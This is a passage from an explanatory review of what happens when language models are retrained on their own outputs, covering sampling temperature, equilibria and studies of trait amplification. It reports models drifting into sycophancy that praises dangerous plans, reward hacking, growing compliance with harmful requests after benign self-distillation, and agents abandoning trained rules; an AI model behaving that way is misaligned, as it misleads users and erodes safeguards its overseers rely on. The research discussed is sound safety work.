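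Choosing a model at random is different from noise in the retraining loop, because it averages over models the developer has already trained and does not move the loop out of a basin. A stable mixture can also be undesirable. In the running example, a company could give half its users the model at 0 and the other half the model at 0.885. This mixture is stable because each model is the best one for the data it produces. A mixture of only models near 0.885 is also nearly stable. Farina and Perdomo point to earlier examples in which stable solutions have the highest possible loss on their own data.

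Their first method needs many deployments, which can be expensive. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, describe a platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can release a new model only a few dozen times a year. They found a method that needs far fewer deployments:

1. Deploy a model from the middle of the set of remaining candidates and estimate the gradient of the loss on the resulting data.
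2. Use the gradient to cut away part of the set, and repeat until very little is left.
3. Calculate weights for the deployed models that make their mixture stable.

A model with d parameters needs roughly d × log(1/ε) deployments, where ε is the largest stability gap the developer accepts. For high accuracy, there is a proof that no method can do much better in the worst case. Noise mainly affects the number of samples per deployment, which grows like 1/ε², or like 1/ε if the loss has positive curvature.

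If the feedback strength is at most 1, the developer can replace the resulting mixture with a single model by averaging the parameters. This can fail with stronger feedback. For example, averaging the models at 0 and 0.885 gives a model at about 0.44, which isn't an equilibrium, and retraining would move it towards 0.

With ten parameters and an accepted gap of 0.01, the method needs about 46 deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors. With a billion parameters, it would need billions. The method also requires a convex loss, and Farina and Perdomo constructed a nonconvex loss for which every mixture has a gap of at least 1/4. The method may therefore be practical for a credit score with a few adjustable weights, but not for retraining a whole language model.

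## How sampling temperature changes the equilibria

Sampling temperature changes both the noise and the drift, which is the loop's average movement per round, whereas batch size changes only the noise. Suppose 80% of a model's replies are undesirable, and the developer draws 90 replies without adding anchor data. On average, 94% of them are undesirable at T = 0.5, 80% at T = 1 and 67% at T = 2, so the drift is +0.14, 0 and −0.13. The standard deviation of the noise rises from 0.025 at T = 0.5 to 0.050 at T = 2. Over many rounds, the change in drift matters much more than the change in noise.

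### Sharpening against curation

The effect is simplest in terms of the log-odds, L = ln(x/(1−x)), which is 0 when half of the replies are undesirable and about 2.2 when 90% are. Sampling at temperature T raises both probabilities to the power 1/T, so it multiplies the log-odds by 1/T. Now let users or a filter keep undesirable replies w times as often as desirable ones. This curation multiplies the odds by w, which adds ln w to the log-odds. Without anchor data, an equilibrium must satisfy

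L = L/T + ln w, which gives L = T ln w / (T − 1).

Suppose w = 0.8, so undesirable replies are kept 80% as often as desirable ones. At T = 0.8, L is −4 × ln 0.8 = 0.89, which corresponds to a share of 0.71.

| Sampling temperature | Equilibrium between 0 and 1 | Small displacements |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | grow |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | grow |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | grow |
| 1.25 | 0.25 | shrink |

The slope of f at these equilibria is 1/T. When T is below 1, the equilibrium is therefore unstable and separates two basins, one leading to no undesirable replies and the other to only undesirable replies. When T is above 1, the equilibrium is stable, and the mean dynamics converge to it from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1.

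At lower sampling temperatures, the equilibrium a model reaches depends more on its starting point and less on curation. If 90% of a model's replies are undesirable at the start, a filter at T = 0.9 has to discard about 22% of the undesirable replies to bring the model into the basin of the desirable equilibrium. At T = 0.5, it has to discard 89%.

The same effect can protect a good model from bad curation. If users keep flattering replies 1.25 times as often as frank ones, the boundary share of flattering replies is 0.44 at T = 0.5, 0.29 at T = 0.8 and 0.12 at T = 0.9. A model that starts with 25% flattering replies eventually stops giving them at T = 0.5 but gives only flattering replies in the end at T = 0.9.

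At T = 1, sampling does not change the log-odds, so curation decides the outcome from any mixed start. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves a more general version for a loop without changes in temperature. In that loop, people are more likely to choose outputs with a higher reward. Retraining only on their choices leads to outputs with the highest reward, and the variation in reward disappears.

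### The running example at other temperatures

The running example has 10% anchor data and no curation, so w = 1. At a general temperature its expected share is

f(x) = 0.9 x^(1/T) / (x^(1/T) + (1−x)^(1/T)).

Setting f(x) = x and taking log-odds gives a condition for any equilibrium other than 0:

1/T = ln(x/(0.9−x)) / ln(x/(1−x)).

For x between 0.5 and 0.9, the right-hand side has a minimum of about 1.464, at x = 0.74. The bad equilibrium therefore exists only up to T = 1/1.464, or about 0.683. As a check, calculating f(0.74) directly gives 0.741 for T = 0.68, just above x, and 0.738 for T = 0.69, just below it.

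| Sampling temperature | Boundary | Stable equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.565 | 0 and 0.885 |
| 0.6 | 0.609 | 0 and 0.856 |
| 0.65 | 0.653 | 0 and 0.822 |
| 0.7 to 1 | none | 0 |
| 1.1 | none | 0.19 |
| 1.25 | none | 0.31 |

Raising the sampling temperature from 0.5 to 0.7 removes the bad equilibrium, as does an anchor share above 17.2%. With only 5% anchor data, the temperature would have to exceed about 0.83 to remove it.

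Temperature also determines whether noise can help the loop escape while the bad equilibrium still exists. The barrier was about 0.16n at T = 0.5, where n is the number of independent training texts per round, and the same calculation gives about 0.012n at T = 0.65. With 100 texts and γ = 0.5, the exponential factor in the waiting time falls from 8 × 10^13 to about 11, and the loop leaves the bad equilibrium after hundreds of rounds on average. Most of this change comes from the weaker drift and the shorter distance to the boundary, since the noise is only slightly stronger.

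Just above the threshold, the mean dynamics always recover, but slowly. With γ = 0.1, they take about 310 rounds to go from 0.85 to 0.55 at T = 0.7 and about 85 rounds at T = 0.8.

Above T = 1, the good equilibrium gets worse. Sampling at these temperatures makes rare replies more common in the data than in the model, so a small share of undesirable replies grows, though a share of exactly zero stays at zero. At T = 1.25, the loop settles at 31% undesirable replies, even though every anchor text is desirable. The best range in this example is therefore between about 0.7 and 1. The range would be different with other anchor shares or kinds of curation.

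### More than two kinds of reply

Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, analysed the same mechanism for any finite number of possible outputs. Their model adds its own samples to a growing data set and retrains on all of it, so the steps shrink like 1/k. They found three regimes:

- At T = 1, the expected probabilities stay the same if training reproduces the data without bias. Even a small persistent training error can move them anywhere.
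- Below T = 1, a few outputs take over. With perfect training, almost every start leads to a single output.
- Above T = 1, some outputs may disappear, and the model generates the remaining ones about equally often.

Marchi and colleagues can treat a limited amount of outside data as a small disturbance to the drift, so it doesn't change these results much. In the running example, larger amounts can remove an equilibrium.

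The two-reply model understates the harm of equal frequencies because it has only one kind of bad reply, whereas most possible strings of words are nonsense. With curation, the share of each kind of output at the equilibrium above T = 1 is proportional to w^(T/(T−1)), where w is how often people keep that kind. Suppose there is one sensible kind of reply and 100 garbled kinds, and people keep each garbled kind a tenth as often as the sensible one. At T = 1.25 the exponent is 5, and garbled replies make up about 0.1% of the total. At T = 2 the exponent is 2, and they make up half.

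### Sampling one word at a time

The two-reply model also applies the temperature to whole replies, while a language model applies it to each token in turn. Suppose a reply has 20 places where, at T = 1, the model picks the right word with probability 97%, and a single wrong word makes the reply undesirable. Then 46% of replies are undesirable.

| Share of undesirable replies | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.25 |
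|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature applied to the two kinds of reply | 41% | 46% | 46% |
| Temperature applied to each word | 2% | 46% | 70% |

Each wrong word is rare, so lowering the temperature nearly eliminates it and raising the temperature makes it much more common. These small changes add up over 20 words, which is why long texts become incoherent at high temperatures even when each word is still usually right. But lowering the temperature strengthens a habit such as opening with praise, if the model makes that choice at one place and praise is already the more likely option. A low temperature can therefore remove one fault from the training data while spreading another.

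Sampling word by word can favour one kind of reply where sharpening whole replies would favour another, as Karan and Du showed in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025). Suppose a frank opening has probability 40% and always leads to the same text, while a flattering one has probability 60% and leads to three equally likely texts. At T = 0.5, sampling word by word produces a flattering reply 69% of the time. Squaring the probabilities of the four complete texts instead gives 0.16 for the frank one and 0.04 for each flattering one, so the frank reply would appear 57% of the time. The next round's data therefore depends on where in the text the replies differ, as well as on the share x.

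*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers almost always combine temperature with a cut-off that removes unlikely words, because a high temperature inflates those words' probabilities. One such cut-off, *top-p* sampling, keeps only the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least p, often 0.95.

The cut-off can bring back equilibria that warm sampling would remove. For example, the two-reply loop with w = 0.8 and T = 1.25 could discard any kind of reply whose probability after the temperature adjustment is 5% or less. If undesirable replies start below about 2.5%, they never enter the data and the model loses them. If they start above about 97.5%, the model loses the desirable replies instead. The loop still has its equilibrium at 25%, but 0% and 100% are also stable.

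### One round of training on warm samples

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, tested how the temperature of the training samples changes a model. They sampled one solution from the model for each of about 10,000 programming problems, trained the model on these solutions without checking them, and tested it on other problems. Training raised the share of test problems that Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved from 42.4% to 55.3%. Changing the temperature of the original model without retraining it gave between 41.3% and 43.5%.

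They explain the gain by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", only one token is right. At a "fork", several tokens could begin a good solution. A low temperature helps the model pick the right token at locks but makes it try fewer approaches at forks, and a high temperature does the opposite. Training on higher-temperature samples with a cut-off removes the wrong tokens at locks and keeps several options open at forks, which no single temperature can do.

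Without a cut-off in the training samples, performance depended mainly on the product of the training and test temperatures and was best when the product was about 1.2. The product also matters in the two-reply model, because training on samples drawn at one temperature divides the log-odds by that temperature, and sampling from the new model divides them again by the test temperature. The effect compounds over repeated rounds. After ten full refits on samples drawn at T = 0.9, even sampling at T = 1 is like sampling the original model at 0.9^10, or about 0.35.

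Zhang and colleagues drew training samples at T = 2 without a cut-off, and about 62% of the outputs contained no code. The model trained on them still solved 48.1% of the problems, provided it was tested at a moderate temperature with a cut-off. Incoherent samples therefore do not always cause harm in a single round. However, the experiment ran for only one round, and a second round without a cut-off would have started from a flatter distribution.

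### Repeated retraining at different temperatures

Two studies retrained small models on their own text for about ten rounds. One of them, *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025), compares several ways of choosing words. The models deteriorated most with methods that always pick the most likely text, the limit of very low temperature. Among the random methods, sampling at T = 0.9 produced the most repetitive text, and diversity fell by 70% for both models. This fits the compounding described above, though comparing T = 0.9 with other methods can't locate a boundary between basins.

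Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, measured how well retrained models predicted real Wikipedia text. Compared with retraining without sampling randomness, a temperature of T = 0.5 made almost no difference. For a single model, T = 1 helped slightly overall, while T = 2 made predictions much worse in the first few rounds before they partly recovered. When 16 models trained on one another's text, T = 2 did lasting harm. These results support the view that sampling at very high temperatures is harmful, but they come from only ten rounds with models of 125 million parameters, so they provide little evidence about where larger models would settle.

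### Sharpening at a nominal temperature of 1

A retraining loop can behave as if its temperature were below 1 even when the setting is 1. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had the small model Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions at T = 1 with a top-p cut-off of 0.95, then trained it on its own answers in two passes. They repeated this for five rounds and tested the model on 600 multiple-choice questions after each round.

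Accuracy hardly changed, falling from 57.3% to 56.7%, but the entropy of the model's answers fell by 60% over four rounds. The original model was far too confident, so Sumit and colleagues first rescaled its confidence to match its accuracy and then kept that correction fixed. After five rounds, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. On the 20% of questions where the model was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

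As in the neutral loop, exact samples from the model's own distribution give an average first update of zero, so the sharpening must have another cause. Sumit and colleagues found two. One is the sampling cut-off, which leaves only the top token when that token has a probability of at least 95%. This applied to 73% of the tokens at the start and 90% after five rounds, so sharper models were trained on even sharper data. The other is the second pass through the answers, which pulls the model further towards the one answer it happened to draw for each question. Changing these two settings had the following effects, alongside three other changes to the training.

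| Training method | Entropy kept per round | Confidence minus accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard loop | 80% | +4.9 points |
| No cut-off (one run) | 86% | +2.6 |
| Single pass | 94% | −1.7 |
| Single pass, no cut-off (one run) | 100% | −7.3 |
| Two samples per question, no cut-off | 90% | −6.9 |
| Less weight on tokens the model already predicts well | 97% | −13.2 |
| Half of the answers replaced with reference answers | 131% | −19.0 |

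A control that trained twice on half of the answers kept only 88% of the entropy, though it took as many training steps as the single pass. Repetition therefore reduces entropy even when the number of steps is the same. With a single pass and no cut-off, entropy stayed flat, as expected from the argument about the average update. Any slow loss of variety through noise alone, as in the neutral loop, was too small to see in five rounds.

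However, steady entropy did not guarantee accurate confidence, since the loop with flat entropy ended up underconfident on the multiple-choice questions. Reference answers, the anchor data here, overcorrected the most. Keeping only the half of the answers in which the model was most confident did the opposite, raising confidence 4.6 points above accuracy, while keeping a random half left it almost unchanged. Selecting confident answers was tested in only one run, but it is a form of curation that works in the same direction as cooler sampling.

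Sumit and colleagues found a simple correction that worked well for most methods. After each round, they chose the temperature at which the model's average entropy on the test questions matched that of the rescaled original. This doesn't require correct answers, yet in all but one case it reduced the calibration error (the typical gap between confidence and accuracy) to within one percentage point of the error from a temperature fitted to the correct answers. The correction changes the confidence that users see, but not the model that enters the next round. When they tried to match the entropy during sampling instead, the model became underconfident, though they ran this only once.

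The study shows that ordinary training choices can cause a drift towards sharper answers, which a developer could mistake for bad luck. It doesn't show that there are two basins, since accuracy stayed nearly constant and the loop ran for only five rounds.

### A loop through the context

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, varied the temperature in a loop without retraining. GPT-4o-mini repeatedly received its own earlier output as part of its input, but its parameters never changed. Sharpening therefore can't build up in the model from one step to the next the way it does in a retraining loop.

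Kaplanski sorted the texts into 12 clusters and tested how well an earlier state predicted a run's final cluster. In simulated dialogues, predictions were right between 57% and 61% of the time at temperatures of 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.2, compared with about 8% for random guesses. Raising the temperature did not make the outcome of these dialogues noticeably harder to predict.

Kaplanski calls the temperature tests exploratory, and there are good reasons for caution. Each test used only 150 cases. When the model simply continued a text, predictions at T = 0.8 were right 52% of the time, compared with 80% in the larger main experiment at the same temperature. The predictions may also have relied partly on recognising the type of prompt. In the main experiment, accuracy for dialogues fell from 60% to 34% on types of prompt the predictor hadn't seen.

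Agreement between repeated runs did change with temperature. When Kaplanski ran the same dialogue twice with different random draws, the two runs agreed on their cluster 48% of the time at T = 0.3 and 34% at T = 1.2. At the two temperatures in between, the figures were 44% and 47%, so most of the fall came at the highest temperature.

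## What happens to unwanted traits when language models are retrained on their own outputs

Repeating a retraining loop with new random seeds shows whether drift or noise determines its outcome. It is drift if all the repeats move the same way, and noise if they split. In the running example with γ = 0.5 and a start at 0.60, about a third of runs go to 0 when each round has ten texts, and practically none do when each round has 1,000.

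The test needs many repeats, since ten runs would all agree 35% of the time even if each had a 10% chance of going the other way. It also counts as drift the effects of anything that stays the same in every repeat, including the prompts, the grader and the starting model. To find out whether chance shaped the starting model, the researcher has to retrain that model as well.

### Seven traits over many rounds

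In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models an unusual trait, then trained each generation on text from the one before. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) The seven traits were sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, misalignment (reckless advice), a mystical tone called "bliss", a superstitious optimism called "lucky", and pessimism about Nvidia shares.

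The researchers made the starting model by fine-tuning an initial model on a few examples of a trait. In every later round, they sampled new text from the latest model and trained the next one on it. GPT-4o-mini scored the replies to 12 questions per trait on a scale from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if the score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above the starting model's.

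They compared three training methods:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the previous model's answers to requests for advice.
- In document training, it learns from free-form documents instead, as it would from web pages.
- In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers to become more likely to give one and less likely to give the other.

In the first two methods, each round normally restarted from the initial model, so a trait could survive only through the text.

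Amplification was rare in both. In document training, only 12 of 270 runs showed it: five for bliss, five for the Nvidia trait and two for misalignment. In Roe and colleagues' examples from Qwen3-32B, the largest model in this test, the trait grew only when each round used 30 documents, and stayed level or faded with 50.

Fine-tuning on answers was just as sensitive to the training settings. The lucky trait grew with 24 starting examples and 30 or 40 answers per round, but with 26 starting examples its score fell almost to zero by the sixth round. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, the bliss score stayed roughly constant, and in some settings the trait lasted 20 rounds without growing.

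Smaller batches are noisier, so this pattern suggests chance. But a smaller batch also means fewer training steps in each round, which changes the drift, so the pattern could also come from that change.

### The same loop with new seeds

Roe and colleagues therefore repeated cases of amplification in fine-tuning ten times each, keeping the starting model but using new seeds for all later sampling and training. A sycophancy case amplified again in five of the ten repeats, a hopelessness case in eight, and one case that had first amplified by chance in none. They then repeated each case ten more times, also retraining the starting model. The table gives the totals for all the repeated cases.

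| Trait | Amplified again, same starting model | Amplified again, retrained starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Nvidia pessimism | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Hopelessness | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, without restarts | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| All | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

The amplification in the lucky and Nvidia cases looks accidental. Roe and colleagues chose these cases because they had amplified once, and a search through many settings will turn up some runs that amplify by chance. All five sycophancy repeats came from a single setting, where the runs split evenly, as they would if the starting model were close to a boundary between two basins.

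Hopelessness, by contrast, increased in most repeats with the same starting model, so much of the increase came from drift. Chance had its effect earlier, when the starting model was trained. Going from 14 to 16 training examples raised that model's hopelessness from 5%, the lowest level tested for, to 40%, and two more examples raised it above 80%. A small chance difference in that first training could therefore leave a model with almost no hopelessness to amplify. For the same reason, many of the retrained models never reached higher levels of a trait, so the last column gives little evidence about drift at those levels.

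For document training, Roe and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size instead of only the seed. The trait faded in most of the altered runs but amplified again in several, so the amplification in those cases wasn't purely accidental either.

The amplified models mostly stopped making sense. The lucky model wrote little except emojis, and hopeless models repeated apologies or echoed the question. Sycophantic models were the worrying exception, because their replies stayed fluent while praising dangerous plans.

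### Why a restart makes traits fade

A restart gives the initial model the same role as anchor data. Suppose training takes the model a fraction g of the way from the initial model to the new text. If the text reproduces the previous model's behaviour without bias, then

x(k+1) = (1 − g) x(initial) + g x(k).

Each round multiplies the distance from the initial model by g. With g = 0.9, about half of the trait is left after six rounds and an eighth after twenty. With more text per round, the trained model matches the data more closely and g gets closer to 1. This is consistent with the bliss scores that held steady with 250 or more answers.

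Researchers also use restarts to find out how a change passes from one generation to the next. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes ten generations of two 7-billion-parameter models. Every generation was fine-tuned from the same base model, so any decline must have passed through the data rather than the parameters.

Traits in actual models can fade more slowly than the equation predicts. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a trait through ten generations in three chains of models. They studied subliminal learning, in which a model acquires another model's trait from data that don't mention it. The first models showed the trait in every reply. A keyword search found it in 55.6% of replies after one step and in 21.1% by the tenth generation. If every step had removed the same fraction as the first, the trait would have appeared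 in 0.3% of replies by then.

They also found that when they removed the default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), the keyword search no longer detected the trait in the tenth generation, but a measurement of the models' internal states still did. A share of zero in the replies is therefore not always an absorbing state. A developer who tracks only the replies could conclude that a trait is gone even though a change of prompt would bring it back.

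### Preference training without restarts

Only DPO without restarts reliably amplified traits. In each round, Roe and colleagues took the preferred answers from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, then trained the latest model further. This imitates users who consistently prefer the newest version. In the experiments with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, bliss grew strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment very little. The lucky trait grew or held steady in most settings and sometimes reached the top of the scale.

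For DPO, Roe and colleagues did not report repeats with different seeds like those in the table. But their runs with different amounts of data and different penalties for changing the model each had their own random draws, and amplification occurred across a wide range of these settings. This suggests drift, and the training method explains its source.

A rough model of the loop shows how. Let L be the log-odds of the trait, and suppose one round adds c times the difference between the latest model's share and the initial model's:

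- without restarts, L(k+1) = L(k) + c (x(k) − x(initial));
- with restarts, L(k+1) = L(initial) + c (x(k) − x(initial)).

Suppose the initial share is 10%, the starting model's share is 20%, and c = 2. Without restarts, the share goes from 20% to 23%, 29%, 37%, 50%, 69% and 88%, because every gain widens the difference that drives the next one. With restarts, it falls to 12% and then to 10%. The numbers are illustrative, but the experiments followed the same pattern. When each round restarted from the initial model, amplification mostly disappeared. It remained only with a constant learning rate and a large data set, and in that case the score stopped rising after the second round.

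Continued training isn't enough by itself to amplify a trait. Roe and colleagues also trained one model on its own documents without restarts and found no amplification. Training a model to imitate its own text doesn't push it in a consistent direction, whereas DPO pushed the model away from the initial one in every round. Amplification under DPO continued even when they took the rejected answers from the model two rounds back, because that model usually had slightly less of the trait.

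DPO also preserved coherence better than the other methods, though sentences became very short. Replies became more varied in most of the amplified runs, unlike in a neutral loop, where diversity falls. The experiments used small data sets and single questions, and results may differ with more varied data.

### Harmless cues and harmful answers

A much smaller push can have a larger effect if it is repeated often enough. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, studied a method in which a model is its own teacher. The teacher sees a request and a short extra cue. The student sees only the request and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word. The updated student then becomes the teacher.

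The training used 20 harmful requests, all of which the models at first refused or answered safely. One cue was the word "Excellent" and another was a remark about liking owls. Neither made the original models more compliant when added to a request. The control was a cue that told the model not to help.

They then tested the models on 440 other unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a standard safety test, and averaged the results over three seeds. When the teacher wrote the training answers with the cue "Excellent" in view, compliance rose from 31% to 97% in Qwen3 14B and from 26% to 94% in Phi-4 14B. When the model wrote the answers without the cue, so that the cue affected only the target probabilities, compliance reached between 47% and 57%. With the control cue, compliance fell or stayed about the same.

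The three runs averaged 97%, so none can have been below 91%. The results were therefore similar across runs, even though each training step used only one generated answer. The control rules out repeated training alone as the cause of the drift. These results show that the drift depended on the cue.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues hypothesize that a cue slightly changes the probabilities of the first few words of an answer, where models often begin to refuse or comply, and that each update builds on the last. Consistent with this, the changes in the trained models were largest in the first few words. If each round added 0.1 to the log-odds of complying, one round would raise compliance from 31% to only 33%, which a safety test could easily miss, but 43 rounds would raise it to 97%.

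A more realistic version replaced the fixed cue with comments from a simulated user. This user was told to accept refusals, and often praised them, but compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 64%. The rise was greater in larger models, at 64 percentage points for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, while the smallest model became slightly less compliant. Larger models respond more strongly to cues, which would increase the drift.

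Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported each model's result, including the 97%, from the point in training where that model scored worst on a separate set of harmful requests, excluding versions that produced nonsense in more than 5% of answers. This selection can exaggerate a small rise, but it is unlikely to explain a rise of 66 points. When training continued for long enough, the models broke down and wrote nonsense. The loop therefore passed through the harmful state, and the experiment gives no evidence of a stable equilibrium there.

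Training on randomly generated harmless requests did not cause misalignment, but training on some harmless requests that the researchers had specially selected did. Performance on mathematics and instruction following stayed intact throughout, so a developer who tested only such abilities would not have noticed the misalignment.

Two earlier papers also found declines. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that every model tested became less safe after training on its own generated data, and that the decline accumulated over the steps. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes AI agents that adapt to rewards during use and gradually abandon the rules they learned in training. Agreement across different models is good evidence of drift, but it can't show how much repeated runs of a single model would vary.

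### Models that start out misaligned

The experiments so far mostly asked whether a fault grows. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, asked whether more training can remove one. They first fine-tuned open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to have one of four faults:

- reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored;
- emergent misalignment, a broad tendency to misbehave that develops from narrow training, here on things like risky financial advice;
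- sycophancy, tested by whether the model confirms a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem;
- reliance on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews.

They then applied seven kinds of consistency training, which trains a model to be consistent with itself. In some methods, the model writes answers, chooses or revises them by its own standards, and is then trained on the results. Activation consistency training teaches the model to process a question containing a misleading hint as it would process the question without the hint. The study covered 602 runs, with five seeds for the smaller models and one for the 70-billion-parameter models.

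| Fault | Runs in which it became less common, all methods | Same, activation method | Average change, activation method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | 100% | −55 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | 95% | −17 points |
| Misleading patterns | 50% | 30% | +10 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | 10% | +19 points |

The activation method gives the clearest result because reward hacking fell in all 20 of its runs. If a rise and a fall were equally likely in each run, and the runs were independent, all 20 would move in the same direction only about two times in a million. The figures for all methods are harder to interpret because the runs differ in model and method as well as seed, so a split such as 63% to 37% need not be due to chance.

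Some methods generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani proved that this selection makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to have it, and less common if they are less likely to. In most cases they measured, higher-scoring answers were about as likely to have the fault as lower-scoring ones. On reward hacking, training on a single unselected answer often worked as well as choosing among many. They concluded that the change came mainly from the overall difference between the training answers and what the model would normally have written.

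Sycophancy was an exception. Training on the model's single most likely answer left it about the same, while several methods that selected or revised answers increased it. Africa and Mani attribute this to sycophantic replies following much the same template, whereas reward hacking takes many forms. Training a model to answer more consistently would then preserve the sycophantic template and remove the more varied reward hacks. Sampling at a low temperature can have a similar effect.

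Consistency training raised sycophancy by about 20 points in base models but left it almost unchanged in models already trained to follow instructions. It also raised the average harm score on harmful requests from 0.003 to 0.113, on a scale from 0 to 1, with increases in 489 of 494 runs.

### When a restart doesn't stop the drift

The planning experiments of Corrêa and colleagues show the limits of restarting. They fine-tuned the original Qwen3 4B afresh in each of five generations, using every valid solution that earlier generations had found. When several generations had solved the same puzzle, they kept only the shortest solution. Their model nevertheless kept improving for several rounds:

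| Puzzle type | Solved by the original model | Solved by the fifth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Rearranging blocks | 52 ± 6 | 154 ± 3 |
| Planning rover missions | 41 ± 8 | 206 ± 5 |
| Pushing boxes (Sokoban) | 33 ± 7 | 97 ± 0.4 |

The numbers are averages over three runs with 1,000 puzzles each, and the gains are many times larger than the spread between runs. The totals were reproducible, but which puzzles the model solved was partly luck. It solved about 154 blocks puzzles in each run, but only 38 in all three.

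The filter was the main source of the drift. Without it, the fifth generation solved 79 of the block puzzles, although it trained on 4,017 solutions instead of 356. A restart resets the parameters but leaves the data unchanged, and here the filter improved the data in each round. In Roe and colleagues' experiments, the restarts worked because nothing in the text kept increasing the trait.

The process that Corrêa and colleagues used to improve a skill people want would also strengthen a fault that people reward. They warn that the reward implicit in users' choices is hard to see or control and could work against safety training, and that any bias in the filter may accumulate over generations.

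### When users learn from the model

Users may also change their own views after talking to a model, and the next model learns from the changed views. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this as a group of one AI system and N − 1 people trying to estimate an unknown number. Each member makes noisy measurements of the number. People give the AI's belief a weight λ₂, and the AI gives each person's belief a weight λ₁. No member accounts for the fact that the beliefs it hears from others partly reflect its own earlier beliefs.

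They proved that the group finds the truth if

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ ≤ 1,

and has zero probability of doing so if the product exceeds 1. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. Above the threshold, confidence in the shared belief grows exponentially, while new measurements add evidence only at a steady rate, so the errors in the early measurements never wash out. Chance picks the false belief and the feedback preserves it, much as early votes can decide which answer a model settles on in majority-vote training.

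Qiu and colleagues also had 100 people, simulated by a small language model, discuss political and social questions with an AI authority that summarised their views. On all four topics, the group converged on a view near one end of the scale. This happened consistently across eight runs, which is evidence of a drift towards agreement. Testing whether chance determines which end the group reaches would require many repeats of the same topic from the same initial opinions.

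Their evidence from real users is weaker. They analysed WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations with ChatGPT models over a year, and measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were. For ideas about morality, politics and religion, variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend in their main measure turned downwards at all three dates when a new model version replaced an old one. When they followed individual frequent users, the estimated effect was negative on all six measures, but only two were statistically significant.

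Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. Nobody can repeat that year with different chance events, so they suggest randomised experiments instead, for example with a browser extension that changes a chatbot's answers for only some users.

### Going back to an earlier version

OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update in April 2025 is a real case of deliberate escape without help from noise. OpenAI finished releasing the sycophantic version on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had noticed a problem and changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and ended the problem for users.

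Detecting the problem was the difficult part. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have stopped the release. More data from the same trial would not have helped, because users' approval was part of what had made the model more sycophantic.

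A rollback changes x but not F. In the running example, rolling back from 0.7 to a version saved at 0.3 works because the mean dynamics then lead to 0, but a version saved at 0.6 would drift back to the bad equilibrium. Even a good saved version can go wrong again if the training itself caused the problem. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published soon after the rollback, attributed the sycophancy to too much reliance on short-term feedback and announced changes to how the company would use feedback. OpenAI later added sycophancy tests to its release process.

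An unwanted trait can persist when its cause remains in the data or in a model already in training, as happened with ChatGPT's mentions of goblins. OpenAI retired the "Nerdy" personality in March 2026, and goblins then appeared less often in GPT-5.4's replies. But they appeared more often in GPT-5.5's replies than in GPT-5.4's, although OpenAI never offered the personality with GPT-5.5. OpenAI had to instruct its coding tool, Codex, not to mention them.

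### Escapes and basins

None of these studies showed a model settling in a bad state and then leaving it through sampling noise. Africa and Mani came closest, since many of their models lost most of their reward hacking. But the consistent direction of the runs points to systematic drift rather than noise, and the main experiments applied only one round of consistency training. They had also created the faults themselves, without checking whether a retraining loop would have preserved them. The experiments in which Roe and colleagues saw traits fade have the same limitation, because a trait that disappears as soon as the loop starts was never at a stable equilibrium of that loop.

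None of the studies directly measured a basin of attraction for aligned behaviour. Roe and colleagues did part of what this requires by varying how strongly the starting model showed a trait, but they repeated only selected cases. A direct measurement would start the same loop from many levels of one trait, run it with many seeds at each level, and follow every run until it settled. The boundary would lie roughly at the starting level where half of the runs end on each side. Even a coarse map with ten levels and 20 runs per level would take 200 complete runs of the loop, and the estimated share of runs ending on each side would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points near the boundary.
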